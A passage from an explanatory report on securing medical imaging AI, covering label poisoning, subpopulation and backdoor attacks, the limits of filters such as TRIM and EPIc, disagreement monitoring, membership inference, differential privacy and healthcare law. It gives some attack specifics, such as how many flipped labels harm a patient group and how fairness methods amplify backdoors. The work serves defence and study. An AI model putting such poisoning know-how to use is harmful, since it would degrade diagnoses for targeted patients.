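Here p is the observed rate and n is the number of patients in the group who have the disease. If the model missed 8 of 20 sick patients, the interval runs from about 19% to 61%, so it does not exclude 20%. If it missed 40 of 100, the interval narrows to about 30% to 50%, which excludes 20%. Where 10% of patients have the disease, finding 100 sick patients means testing about 1,000 people from that group.

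The smaller result is still a reason to collect more cases. A model with a true FNR of 20% would miss eight or more of 20 sick patients only about 3% of the time. But a hospital that checked 17 separate groups of this size would have about a 43% chance of seeing at least one such result by luck. It therefore makes sense to treat a surprising result as preliminary and test the model again on new patients from that group.

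Counting X-rays instead of patients makes a result look more certain than it is, because several images of one person tend to produce the same error. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the gap in detection rates that chance would produce between groups was typically 1.44 times as large when they accounted for repeated images. If the 100 cases above were images rather than patients, and the same factor applied, the interval would widen to about 26% to 54%.

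Chance also creates a gap between the best and worst groups. At one of the two hospitals, the median race difference in AUC was 0.034, and chance alone would have produced 0.033. A difference typically had to exceed about 0.065 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could have missed a smaller real difference.

### Labels, edits and earlier versions

Re-reading X-rays to check their labels works best when the hospital samples each patient group separately. Suppose 20% of the X-rays from patients under 20 showed pneumonia and an attacker changed three-quarters of those labels to "no finding". About 16% of the group's "no finding" labels would then be false, so a radiologist who re-read 50 X-rays with that label would find about eight cases of pneumonia on average. In the pneumonia dataset that Kulkarni and colleagues used, a random sample of 50 training images would include only about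 three from young patients.

If the attacker had changed only 10% of the pneumonia labels, the same sample of 50 would include none of the false labels about 29% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how often ordinary labelling mistakes affect one group more than another. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that nobody had tested the labelling programs separately on different groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists' uncertainty in the CheXpert collection was similar across groups, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of the gaps between groups in that collection. But a radiologist can be confidently wrong, so similar uncertainty does not rule out biased labels.

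Provenance records can show who changed a label, when, and with which version of which program. They are most useful for catching edits made after the first labelling. If a dishonest labeller enters a false answer the first time, the record looks ordinary, although a reviewer could compare that labeller's answers with those of colleagues. An attacker with administrator rights might also alter the records, so a copy should be kept where those rights don't allow changes.

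The comparison with an earlier version is more sensitive if both versions score the same patients. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 100 pneumonias and the new one misses 40, including 22 that the old version found, but finds two that the old version missed. If the versions were equally good, a changed answer would be as likely to fix an error as to cause one, and a split at least this lopsided against the new version would occur only about twice in 100,000 comparisons. A difficult set of cases cannot explain the change because the patients are the same.

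Comparing vendors works only if their models are independent. Lotfinia and colleagues built classifiers on many different image networks, including one with random weights, and the race gaps in false alarms persisted, so replacing the base network would not have removed this kind of bias. But all the classifiers learned from the same sets of labels. Two vendors that train on the same public data could share an ordinary bias or a planted one.

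### How automatic filters did

Some defences search the training data for false records automatically. One filter, TRIM, trains a model, removes the records whose labels fit its predictions worst, and repeats the process on the rest. SEVER removes records that would push the model's weights in an unusual direction. Jagielski and colleagues tried both against their attack on a face-recognition model. These are the results for four clusters of faces when false records outnumbered genuine ones by two to one:

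| Cluster | Target damage without a filter | With TRIM | With SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | −2% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 6% | 17% |
| 3 | 29% | 19% | 18% |
| 4 | 24% | 26% | 18% |

TRIM repaired the first cluster completely and made the fourth slightly worse. The researchers had given both filters the exact number of false records, which a real defender would not know.

TRIM can fail because it uses the model's own predictions to select records for removal. When false labels dominate a group, the model learns the false rule, and the genuine records fit it badly. The researchers showed this with an artificial group of 20 genuine records and 30 false ones. TRIM removed genuine records, which strengthened the attack.

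Two other filters use the model's internal values for each training record. Activation clustering groups the records by these values and removes a suspicious cluster. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the values vary most and removes the records furthest along it.

| Data | Filter | False records found | Training data removed | Target damage before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
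| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2% → 18.8% |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2% → 29.0% |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6% → 47.7% |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6% → 51.7% |

On the face data, activation clustering found every false record but discarded roughly 1,800 records to remove about 40 false ones. Losing so much good data left the targeted group little better off. On the film-review data, spectral signatures removed 15% of the records and caught about 15% of the false ones, no better than removing records at random.

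### What the impossibility result proves

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no purely automatic defence can reliably stop a subpopulation attack. Suppose a group has 200 records labelled "pneumonia", and an attacker adds 200 similar ones labelled "no finding". If a program decides each group's answer from that group's records alone, the two labels are tied, and nothing in the data shows which labels are false.

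The theorem applies to a learning method that answers a yes-or-no question by making a separate decision for each group, using a dataset of n records from k groups that do not overlap. There is always an attack with at most n/k false records that leaves the method less than a 50% chance of producing the same model as before. With 20,000 records and 100 groups, 200 false records are enough.

A second part of the theorem covers small groups. If the smallest group makes up a share w of the population, fewer than 2wn false records are enough, with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). If that group supplies 0.5% of 2,000 records, fewer than 20 false records are enough, with a probability above 99%.

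The assumptions limit how far this applies to hospitals. Some simple methods, such as giving each patient the most common label among similar patients, do decide group by group. For neural networks, the evidence is only experimental. In the researchers' own attacks, accuracy did not fall to zero in any group, even when false records outnumbered genuine ones two to one.

The proof also does not account for human help. A hospital that checks a varied set of labels by hand has information that the training data alone cannot provide. Jagielski and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence, but it works only if the checked labels include the group under attack.

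### When a defence harms the minority

Filters can also mistake unusual patients for an attack. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) tested EPIc, a newer filter that removes records that affect training differently from the rest. The tests used datasets of bird and celebrity photographs, each with some rare groups, such as water birds on land or blond men.

EPIc stopped most of the attacks almost completely, but it removed the rarest group's records at nearly the same rate as the false ones. In one test on celebrity images, the lowest accuracy for any group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented EPIc from deleting rare images. Overall accuracy was about 94% either way, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the difference.

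EPIc also reduced the damage from a subpopulation attack to about zero. But the targets in that test came from well-represented groups, so the result is weak evidence that the filter would protect a small group whose genuine records also look unusual.

A method meant to make a model fairer can make an attack stronger. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a first model and assumes that the records it gets wrong belong to a neglected minority. It then repeats those records in the training data for a second model. False records are also hard to learn, and the method picked out at least 98% of them. In the celebrity photographs, a backdoor worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the method from repeating the false records. In a subpopulation attack on the bird photographs, the relative loss of accuracy in the target group rose from 0.8% to 31.4%.

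A hospital that assumes a gap is ordinary bias could therefore make poisoning worse by trying to close the gap. Combining the fairness methods with the filters did not solve the problem. The researchers also proved that, under some conditions, false records are harder to learn than those of a genuine minority, so a rule based only on difficulty cannot tell them apart.

Other repairs may help patients without revealing whether the cause was an attack or ordinary bias, because similar repairs can reduce the harm from either. Askari and Golnari found that removing easily read demographic information from X-ray models reduced age gaps in underdiagnosis. Zheng and colleagues found that a similar step limited the harm from deliberately flipped cancer labels.

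Setting a separate threshold for each group can also correct a shift in scores, whatever caused it. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining thresholds before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that thresholds for small groups are unreliable, and that the number of thresholds grows quickly when patients belong to several groups.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends measuring a filter's false alarm rate separately for each legitimate group. A filter that wrongly removes 2% of all records might wrongly remove 30% of those from children. Some newer filters compare the training data with a small trusted sample of 10 to 1,000 records. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these filters to also remove too many records from some groups unless the sample is balanced between groups, which is hard when a group has few patients.

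A trusted starting point can also help detect later changes. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proposes a method, with mathematical proofs, for deciding whether an attacker has poisoned a data source that was once clean. A hospital could use such a method on a supplier's later deliveries only if it knew the first one was clean.

### Estimates of how long an attack would last

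Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare AI. They estimated how long each would go unnoticed, including three to six months for an operating-room scheduler, six to 12 months for a pneumonia model, more than a year for a model that hospitals train together, and three to five years for organ allocation. These are expert judgements, with no documented attacks to check them against. The researchers have medium confidence in five of the scenarios and low confidence in the other three.

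According to the article, 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a model regardless of dataset size. But the success rates it cites are for inputs that contain a trigger, and many come from tests on everyday images. Its X-ray scenario assumes 250 to 300 altered images among a million are enough. An attack without a trigger, like the one by Kulkarni and colleagues, may take much more work.

The article proposes detecting such attacks with MEDLEY, a system that two of the article's authors had helped to develop. A hospital would run several models on the same patients and record how often the models disagreed. Staff would first measure the normal level of disagreement, then investigate if it rose suddenly for one patient group or one kind of decision. The models could come from different vendors or include older versions of the same model.

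Disagreement between two models is useful because the hospital can count it without knowing the correct diagnosis. Suppose the models normally disagree about 4% of patients, or 20 out of 500 young people. If one model is then poisoned and misses 20 pneumonias that the other still finds, disagreements could double to 40. Such a jump would rarely happen by chance, but a new scanner might also cause it.

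Nobody has tested MEDLEY as a defence against poisoning in a hospital. Abtahi and colleagues say its computing costs, false alarm rate and effect on doctors' workload are unknown. They also recommend systems whose answers must obey medical rules, such as a dental program that measures 13 points on the face and can reject impossible positions. Such rules would catch some errors, but they would not catch a false "no finding" on a chest X-ray, because that is a medically possible answer.

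### Does privacy law prevent detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) make poisoning harder to find. In their clearest example, 200 to 500 people make appointments over 12 to 18 months and describe false symptoms. An AI note-taker records what they say, and the hospital later trains a model on the notes. Each visit looks legitimate by itself, so staff would have to compare many patients' records to notice the pattern. The researchers say hospitals often avoid such comparisons for fear of breaking privacy law.

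The same article acknowledges that both laws allow data processing for healthcare operations and legitimate security purposes, and it calls the difficulties "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". HIPAA's definition of healthcare operations includes quality assessment, and a hospital can use its records for that without each patient's permission. Calculating a model's error rate for women, or re-reading a sample of labels, fits well under quality assessment.

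The GDPR's limits on automated decisions are also less of an obstacle than the article suggests. Article 22 concerns decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Flagging a batch of training data for an expert to review is not such a decision, though refusing someone an appointment because a program flagged their visits as suspicious could be.

The argument is stronger when several hospitals are involved, because they often cannot inspect one another's records. They could still share the number of sick patients and missed cases in each group, but would have to take care with very small groups, where even a count might identify someone.

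### AI agents as security auditors

Many hospitals lack the staff to test a model's security. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions. It had to write its own code to measure four things: whether small changes to the inputs fooled the model, how well membership inference worked, whether predicted risks matched real outcomes, and how far a patient's data had to move before the prediction changed.

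The agents tested six models, three for diagnosing breast cancer and three for predicting death in intensive care. Each agent audited every model three times.

| Agent | Complete, correct audits | Cost of 18 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o failed to submit a file five times and submitted an empty one once. In the remaining failure, it got the four test results right but combined them incorrectly, reporting an overall score of 34.84 instead of 56.84. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions were from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may do better.

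Eniolade gave the agents step-by-step outlines of the attacks, so the study shows that agents can carry out an audit but doesn't show whether they can decide what to test. All six models were much simpler than the neural networks that read X-rays. The membership test gave only an overall result, not one for each patient.

None of the four tests looked for data poisoning or compared errors between patient groups. Such a comparison would need simpler code than these attacks, so a capable agent could probably write it. The hospital would still have to supply reliable diagnoses for enough patients in each group.

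## Minimisation: holding less data and granting less access

A hospital can limit the damage from an attack before anyone detects it. Data minimisation means collecting, copying, keeping and exposing no more data than the purpose requires. Access should be limited in the same way, so that people and programs can read, change or query only what their work requires.

| Practice | What it limits | What it leaves open |
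|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | How much a thief learns about each patient | Tampering with the remaining data |
| Fewer copies | Theft and tampering at suppliers | Attacks on the original data or the finished model |
| Shorter retention | Theft of old records | What a model has already learned from them |
| Verified deletion after a contract | Theft from former vendors | Models the vendor trained before the deletion |
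| Narrow write permissions | Poisoned labels and altered weights | Theft, and false entries by people who must write |
| Limited queries | Testing many patients, or copying a model through its answers | One query about one patient |
| Less precise outputs | Membership inference | Poisoning, and theft of records |

Most of the evidence for these practices is indirect. It comes from breaches, which show what thieves could reach where a practice was missing, and from laboratory attacks, which show what an attacker needs to succeed.

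### Fewer fields and fewer copies

*Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams* (2025) distinguishes between removing records (the rows of a table) and removing fields (the columns). A model that reads chest X-rays does not need Social Security numbers, and if the vendor never receives them, they cannot be stolen from it. The thief who broke into Unlimited's data centre took scanned identity cards as well as diagnoses. Suppliers can reduce the number of such scans exposed to theft by deleting them after checking them.

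Removing data does not reduce the risk by the same proportion. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a study of video surveillance, notes that research on minimisation often concentrates on shrinking the dataset and gives little attention to measuring the remaining privacy risk. In the emergency data that Knolle and colleagues attacked, some patients stayed highly exposed even when the attacker knew only 20 of the 64 fields. But the models had trained on all 64, so the test does not show how exposed patients would be if a hospital had collected only 20.

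Every extra copy of a dataset is another place to steal or alter it. Federated learning avoids one large copy, but the updates that hospitals send can reveal something about their records, so some projects use secure aggregation. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* describes it as a practical minimum for real projects, because the coordinator sees only the combined update. But in its basic form it also stops the coordinator from checking one hospital's update for poisoning or taking the median of all the updates, so the project loses some protection against a dishonest partner.

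### Retention and deletion

Data on Baylor Scott & White's patients was exposed because a former vendor still had it on old systems. Deleting every copy when the contract ended would have prevented this. A vendor's copies may include backups, test systems, exports held by subcontractors and the documents in a retrieval store.

A vendor's certificate of deletion is only a statement by the vendor that it deleted the data. A hospital has better evidence if it kept a list of the copies from the start, receives a deletion log for each one and confirms that the old connections no longer work. It can also encrypt the data with a key that it controls and destroy the key when the contract ends. Any forgotten copies then become unreadable, unless someone stored a decrypted version.

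Deleting records does not change a model that has already trained on them. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's old records can shift the model's predictions for that patient's later records, even when the patient's health has changed. For example, a model trained on several normal X-rays of one person might give too low a pneumonia score when that person develops the disease. This harm requires no attacker, and removing names from the training data does not prevent it. To be sure of removing the deleted records' influence, the developer would have to retrain the model without them.

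Deleting data early can also destroy evidence of tampering. An investigator needs earlier versions of the model, the original labels and a log of changes. Hashes and change logs can contain very little patient data, so a hospital can keep them longer than the X-rays. Old models can still reveal whether a particular patient's data was used to train them, so they belong in restricted storage.

### Permission to write

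Suppose that a fifth of the 1,244 training and validation images from patients under 20 in the pneumonia study, or about 249, showed pneumonia. An attacker would have to change the labels on 187 of these images to flip three-quarters of them. If ten labellers split the images at random and could change only their own labels, one dishonest labeller could flip about 25 of the 249, or 10%. The study gives little reason to expect serious harm at that rate.

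The protection depends on how the labelling firm divides the work. If one specialist labels all the children's X-rays, that person controls every label in the group. Anyone who can edit the finished label file can change all 187 labels at once, so it makes sense to require a second person's approval for changes to that file. Even fewer accounts need write access to the model weights, because the server that runs the model only has to read them.

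These limits do nothing to stop theft, and an administrator may be able to override them.

### Limiting queries and rounding scores

To carry out membership inference, an attacker needs access to the model, data about the patient and computers running similar models, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026). A hospital can do little to stop attackers from running similar models, because they can use public X-ray models. But it can restrict who uses its own model, and if it holds less data, thieves will have fewer records to test.

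A cap on queries slows down anyone who wants to test many people. With a limit of 50 queries a day, testing 10,000 stolen X-rays would take 200 days. The cap does not prevent the basic attack, which needs only one query per patient. More thorough attacks are easier to obstruct because they need more queries. For models trained on slightly altered copies of images, Knolle and colleagues queried 16 altered versions of each image. In their attack on the public X-ray models, they also compared each patient's score with 500 others, but an attacker testing many patients would collect those scores anyway, so the extra queries would not look suspicious.

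*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, recommends requiring logins, limiting each user's queries and logging every query. None of this helps after a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then query a private copy.

Less precise answers also give an attacker less information. A model might give a patient's X-ray a score of 96% if the patient was in the training set and 90% if not, but both scores would appear as "flagged" if the model reported only a yes or a no. An attacker could recover some of the lost detail by gradually altering the X-ray until the answer changed, but this takes many queries, so rounding works best together with a query limit. Knolle and colleagues attacked exact scores, so their results do not show how much rounding would help.

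Radiologists may want more than a yes or no from the model, and showing them "low", "medium" or "high" could be a reasonable compromise. Auditors need the exact scores to calculate AUC or compare versions of the model, so the hospital can keep these in a log that ordinary users cannot open.

### Why removing names is not enough

A combination of ordinary facts can identify a person as well as a name does. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients in a year and shares their diagnoses with only sex, year of birth and date of admission attached. With 80 possible birth years, there are 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 combinations. If each combination were equally likely, about 84% of patients would be the only person with theirs. Anyone who knew a neighbour's year of birth and date of admission could probably find that neighbour's record and read the diagnosis.

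The figure is lower for real patients, who are concentrated in the older age groups, but adding one more field would raise it again. Coarser fields would lower it more. If the hospital gave only the decade of birth and the month of admission, the 192 possible combinations would average 52 patients each.

Replacing names with codes works for a short table but not for a full medical history, which contains hundreds of details. Knolle and colleagues note that experts increasingly regard it as insufficient for large datasets with many details about each person. An X-ray can itself serve as an identifier, because anyone with another copy of the file can match the two.

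### The conflict over demographic labels

Age, sex, race and insurance status are sensitive, and an attacker can use them to choose a target. Deleting them leaves less to steal, but it also prevents anyone from comparing error rates between groups. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) tested X-ray models on five collections, but could compare groups only by age and sex because its versions of the data did not include race. One collection gave the patient's age for only 4,234 of its 18,000 X-rays.

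Deleting demographic labels also gives limited protection, because a thief can often infer them from the images. When Askari and Golnari trained simple programs on the internal values of one X-ray network, the programs predicted sex almost perfectly, age with an AUC of 0.90 and race with an AUC of 0.78. Deleting race therefore withholds more from a thief than deleting sex. An attacker who selects a cluster of similar images needs no demographic labels.

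Hospitals could audit their models using patients' true demographic labels, stored separately from the X-rays. The vendor receives X-rays with random study numbers and returns a score for each number. At the hospital, an analyst who cannot edit the training data matches the scores to a protected table of demographics and reports the errors for each group. This is better than using predicted labels, because mistakes in those labels would mix the groups together and make a real gap between them look smaller.

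Anyone who stole data from the vendor would then get the images but not the table. Someone with access to both could still match them, and the arrangement takes more staff time than sending the vendor everything in one file.

### Removing demographic signals from CT scans

A developer can try to remove demographic information from the images' internal representation instead of deleting a column. In the lung-scan experiment described earlier, Zheng and colleagues trained a network to compress the 1,408 numbers for each scan into 500 and then rebuild the originals. They trained a second network to predict age and sex from the 500 numbers, and trained the first to make those predictions fail.

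Afterwards, a simple classifier's AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.999 to 0.669, and the average error in predicting age rose from 2.7 to 4.2 years. The patients were all between 55 and 74, so guessing the average age every time would be about as accurate.

When the researchers then flipped the cancer labels of one sex, detection rates for the two sexes never differed by more than 0.046, compared with nearly 1 for the original numbers.

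Accuracy did not fall when the labels were correct. It was 98.6% for cancer within one year, both before and after the change, and 97.7% for cancer within two years. Few people in a screening trial develop cancer so soon, so a model that never predicted cancer would also have high accuracy. The AUC rose slightly, which is better evidence that the model still worked.

The paper reports the gap for the poisoned models, but not their accuracy or detection rates. The gap would be zero whether a model found 90% of cancers in both sexes or only 10%, so it is unclear whether the method stopped the harm or spread it to everyone.

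The separability formula from Jones and Glocker suggests that some of the harm would spread beyond the targeted group. About 59% of the training images came from men. Suppose an attacker labels all the men's cancers "no cancer", and a model trained on correct labels would have scored a clear cancer at 0.9. If the poisoned model can detect a patient's sex, it scores that cancer near 0 in men and at 0.9 in women. If it cannot, it scores the cancer at about 0.41 × 0.9, or 0.37, in both. With a threshold of 0.5, it would then miss the cancer in women as well as men, and the gap between them would be zero.

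A small target group would fare better. If the attacker poisoned only 5% of patients, the shared score would fall from 0.9 to about 0.86, and the model would still find the cancer. Harm that spreads to everyone is also easier to notice in the overall results. Zheng and colleagues poisoned the labels of only men or only women, so they did not test a small group. They also did not test removing race.

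Some demographic information may also remain after attempts to remove it. Askari and Golnari used a different method to remove it from X-ray representations, but a more flexible program could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.994 on one network. On another network, the removal cut the excess underdiagnosis of patients under 40 from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. But the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it. The removal lowered diagnostic AUC by between 0.01 and 0.02.

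### When collecting less harms small groups

Removing patients from a dataset is riskier for small groups than removing fields is. If a developer kept a random half of the pneumonia training and validation images, those from patients under 20 would fall from 1,244 to about 622 and those from patients over 80 from 247 to about 124, leaving the model fewer examples to learn from. An audit would also be less reliable if the test set shrank in the same way.

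If fewer patients' records were collected, those left out would no longer be exposed through the model, but the few who remained could become easier to detect because fewer similar records would surround theirs. Knolle and colleagues found that small groups were often over-represented among the most exposed patients. They compared different groups and did not test the effect of shrinking one, so the added risk to the remaining patients is an inference.

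If members of minority groups see that medical AI serves them worse and exposes them to more risk, they may become less willing to contribute data, which would make their share of the training set even smaller. A developer who needs to cut a dataset could start with repeated, nearly identical images from well-represented patients.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a training method with a proven limit on how much one record can change the resulting model. Let M be the training method, D a training set and D′ the same set with one record changed. For every possible set of results S, the method must satisfy:

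Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability over the random choices made during training. If ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are both 0, the record makes no difference. A larger ε allows a larger difference. δ is a small extra allowance, which researchers often set to about one divided by the number of records.

Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the usual method changes ordinary training in two ways. The program calculates how each record would shift the model's weights and shrinks any shift that exceeds a fixed size. It then averages the shifts and adds random noise before updating the weights. Georgios Kaissis, a senior author of the *Nature* study, says in the Technical University of Munich statement that the method makes small changes to the training data that "do not affect the model's calculations". This is a simplification, because the noise is added to the updates rather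 than the training data, and it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

The inequality leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let D contain a patient's record and D′ contain another record in its place, and let S be all the results that would make the attacker say "this patient was in the training set". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate (FPR). Substituting them gives:

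TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | Most members an attack can detect at an FPR of 1% | At an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20% | 2% |
| 6 | No useful limit | 40% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so with a 1% false-positive rate the formula's upper limit on the detection rate is 2,981%, which rules out nothing because no rate can exceed 100%. The guarantee is strong at ε = 1, where at most 23% of an attacker's positive results could be correct if 10% of the people tested were in the training set.

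These limits describe the worst case. An attack on a model trained at ε = 8 may still fail, but the mathematics does not guarantee that it will.

The guarantee also weakens with each training run on the same records. A vendor that trained 12 monthly versions at ε = 1 each would reach a total of ε = 12 by simple addition, though more careful accounting gives a lower figure. Queries to a finished model do not add to the total, because the model no longer uses the records. Mohammadi and colleagues say this when explaining the theory but contradict it in their discussion, where they treat each query as using up some of the protection. Query limits still make the model harder to copy.

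### The test on real patients' records

Knolle and colleagues tested differential privacy on the electrocardiograms and the mammograms, training 200 models at each level of protection. Patients' exposure fell as ε decreased. In most cases, no patient's attack AUC exceeded the limit implied by the guarantee, although many patients had contributed several records.

At ε = 1, however, the detection rate for some patients exceeded the limit for a single record. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covered single records, because these patients had more than one. A patient with k records has a guarantee of only kε. With four records at ε = 1, the limit on detection at a 1% false positive rate rises from 2.7% to about 55%. δ also becomes about 31 times as large, by the formula in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022).

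The difference matters most for patients with many images. The mammogram collection averaged more than 18 images per patient, and a record-level guarantee of ε = 1 provides almost no assurance of privacy for a patient with 18 records.

The solution is to apply the limit to patients instead of records. The training program has to select all of a patient's images together and limit their combined effect, which requires data linking each patient's images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could guarantee protection only for each X-ray, partly because one of their collections had no patient identifiers, though a random code for each patient would have been enough. A hospital that strips out every identifier can therefore end up with weaker protection.

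Two groups can also face different real risks under the same ε. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) measured such differences in models trained on everyday datasets, including faces and handwritten digits. Its modified training method reduced the differences in all but one setting.

### Why protection weakens with every poisoned record

Limiting each record's influence also limits what an attacker can do with one false record. Suppose that training on clean data at ε = 1 produces a model that fails patients under 20 in one training run out of 1,000. One poisoned record can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000, and k records can multiply the original probability by up to e^(kε). Five records can therefore raise it to as much as 148 in 1,000, and with seven the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out any result.

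Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a general form of this rule:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean)

J is the attacker's average cost, which measures how far the finished model is from what the attacker wants. To divide J by τ, an attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records. Halving it takes at least seven records at ε = 0.1, but this lower bound falls to one at ε = 1.

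An attack on a patient group uses far more poisoned records. To guarantee that 187 flipped labels could not halve the attacker's cost, ε would have to be about 0.004 or lower, which is much stricter than the values medical researchers use. The formula also assumes that δ is zero. If δ is above zero, the attacker's cost could in theory fall to zero.

In experiments on simple models, Ma and colleagues' attacks did less damage than the theoretical maximum, and they worked only when the attacker could poison enough records. Differential privacy may therefore protect better in practice than the formula guarantees. But it defends against a handful of false records, and a hospital would be unwise to rely on it against someone who can edit a whole label file.

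Local differential privacy, in which each participant adds noise to their own data before sending it, can make poisoning easier. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2019) studied systems that use this method to estimate how common something is. Stronger privacy made the attacks more effective, because honest participants added more noise while the attacker's fake participants added none.

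### How much accuracy small groups lose

Noise can hide a small group's contribution to the model. Suppose each record can change a weight by at most 1 and the noise typically changes it by about 20. If 1,000 adults' records all change the weight in the same direction, the noise hardly matters, but it can hide the effect of ten children's records, which is at most 10.

The review by Mohammadi and colleagues found that medical models usually stay accurate at an ε of around 10 and often lose a lot of accuracy at around 1. The loss varies with the data. In one set of abdominal CT scans, AUC fell from 99.7% to 99.3% at ε = 8 and to 92% at ε = 0.5. In a study of skin images, accuracy fell from 69% to about 43% at ε = 3.

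Only five of the 74 studies compared patient groups, and their results conflict. In a test on speech disorders, private training reduced performance more for some age groups than for others. In a large X-ray study, the loss depended on how hard the diagnosis was, not on the group's size. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* cites several studies in which private training widened the gaps for under-represented groups.

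Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues provide some of the most detailed recent evidence. They trained models to recognise five findings on chest X-rays and measured the AUC separately for each sex and for three age bands. These are averages over the five collections, without privacy and with ε of at most 1:

| What the network had learned from beforehand | AUC, all patients | AUC, worst group |
|---|---|---|
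| Labelled chest X-rays | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.84 → 0.78 |
| Labelled chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.84 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.70 |
| Unlabelled everyday photographs | 0.86 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.66 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| Nothing | 0.64 → 0.52 | 0.61 → 0.50 |

Starting with a network pretrained on chest X-rays reduced the performance lost to strict privacy more than any other method compared. On two of the collections, training only a small set of added weights roughly halved the remaining loss. Pretraining on X-rays helped most on the smallest collection, which had 12,000 training images. The AUC of a network pretrained on labelled photographs fell from 0.89 to 0.59 on that collection, but only from 0.88 to 0.75 on one with about 80,000 training images. A hospital that collects less data may therefore lose more performance under strict privacy.

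Under strict privacy, the networks that had not been pretrained had the narrowest gap between age bands, at 3.6 points, but they were barely better than guessing for everyone. As in the CT experiment, a small gap can mean that care is equally good or equally bad, so the researchers recommend reporting the worst group's result next to the gap.

The results are less informative about rare patients. The group with the worst results was usually people aged 70 or over, who are common in these data (the median age in one collection was 68). The youngest band included everyone under 40, so its average might not show a severe loss among children.

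The best starting network had been trained on 153,255 X-rays of another hospital's patients, and private training on new data does not protect those patients. When the training on new data was private, protecting the earlier patients as well lowered the AUC by about five points. Even then, their guarantee was ε = 7.93, which sets no useful limit on the success of an attack with a 1% false positive rate.

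## What contracts and law require of vendors and hospitals

Most practices that limit damage are voluntary. American and European law requires hospitals and vendors to protect patient records, but none of the main rules that apply to clinical AI in December 2026 expressly requires anyone to test a model for poisoning.

| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Harm it covers | Adversarial testing of the model | Results by patient group |
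|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | In force | Providers, insurers and vendors that handle patient information | Theft and alteration of identifiable records | No | No |
| Revised HIPAA Security Rule | Proposed and delayed | The same | The same | No, but yearly attempts to break into computer systems | No |
| US law on device cybersecurity | In force | Manufacturers of connected devices | Theft and tampering | Not named | No |
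| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Issued January 2025 | Nobody | Theft, tampering and unequal accuracy | Recommends security tests | Recommended |
| US rule on patient-care decision tools | Applied from May 2025 | Providers and insurers with federal funding | Unequal harm | No | No set measure |
| GDPR | In force | Hospitals and vendors | Theft and alteration of personal data | Not named | No |
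| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | From August 2028 for medical devices | Mainly vendors | Theft, tampering and bias | Not named | In the product's documentation |

### HIPAA protects records better than models

HIPAA lets a hospital share patient information with a vendor only under a written business associate agreement. The agreement limits what the vendor may do with the information, and the vendor must protect it and hold subcontractors to the same limits. Under the minimum-necessary rule, both sides must also make reasonable efforts to use and share no more than the purpose requires. The rule doesn't list permitted fields, so a hospital has to decide, for example, whether a vendor training an X-ray model needs each patient's date of birth or only their age.

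HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and vendors to protect electronic patient information from improper alteration as well as theft, and vendors must report unauthorised changes to the hospital as security incidents. The requirement to notify the public is narrower, because the definition of a breach leaves out alteration. A vendor that found flipped labels in identifiable records would have to tell the hospital, but the hospital might not have to tell anyone else.

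These duties end once the data no longer identify anyone. HIPAA treats a record as de-identified if someone has removed 18 kinds of identifier, or if an expert judges the remaining risk of identifying the patient to be very small. An attacker who flipped the labels on de-identified X-rays at a labelling firm could ruin a model without touching any data HIPAA protects.

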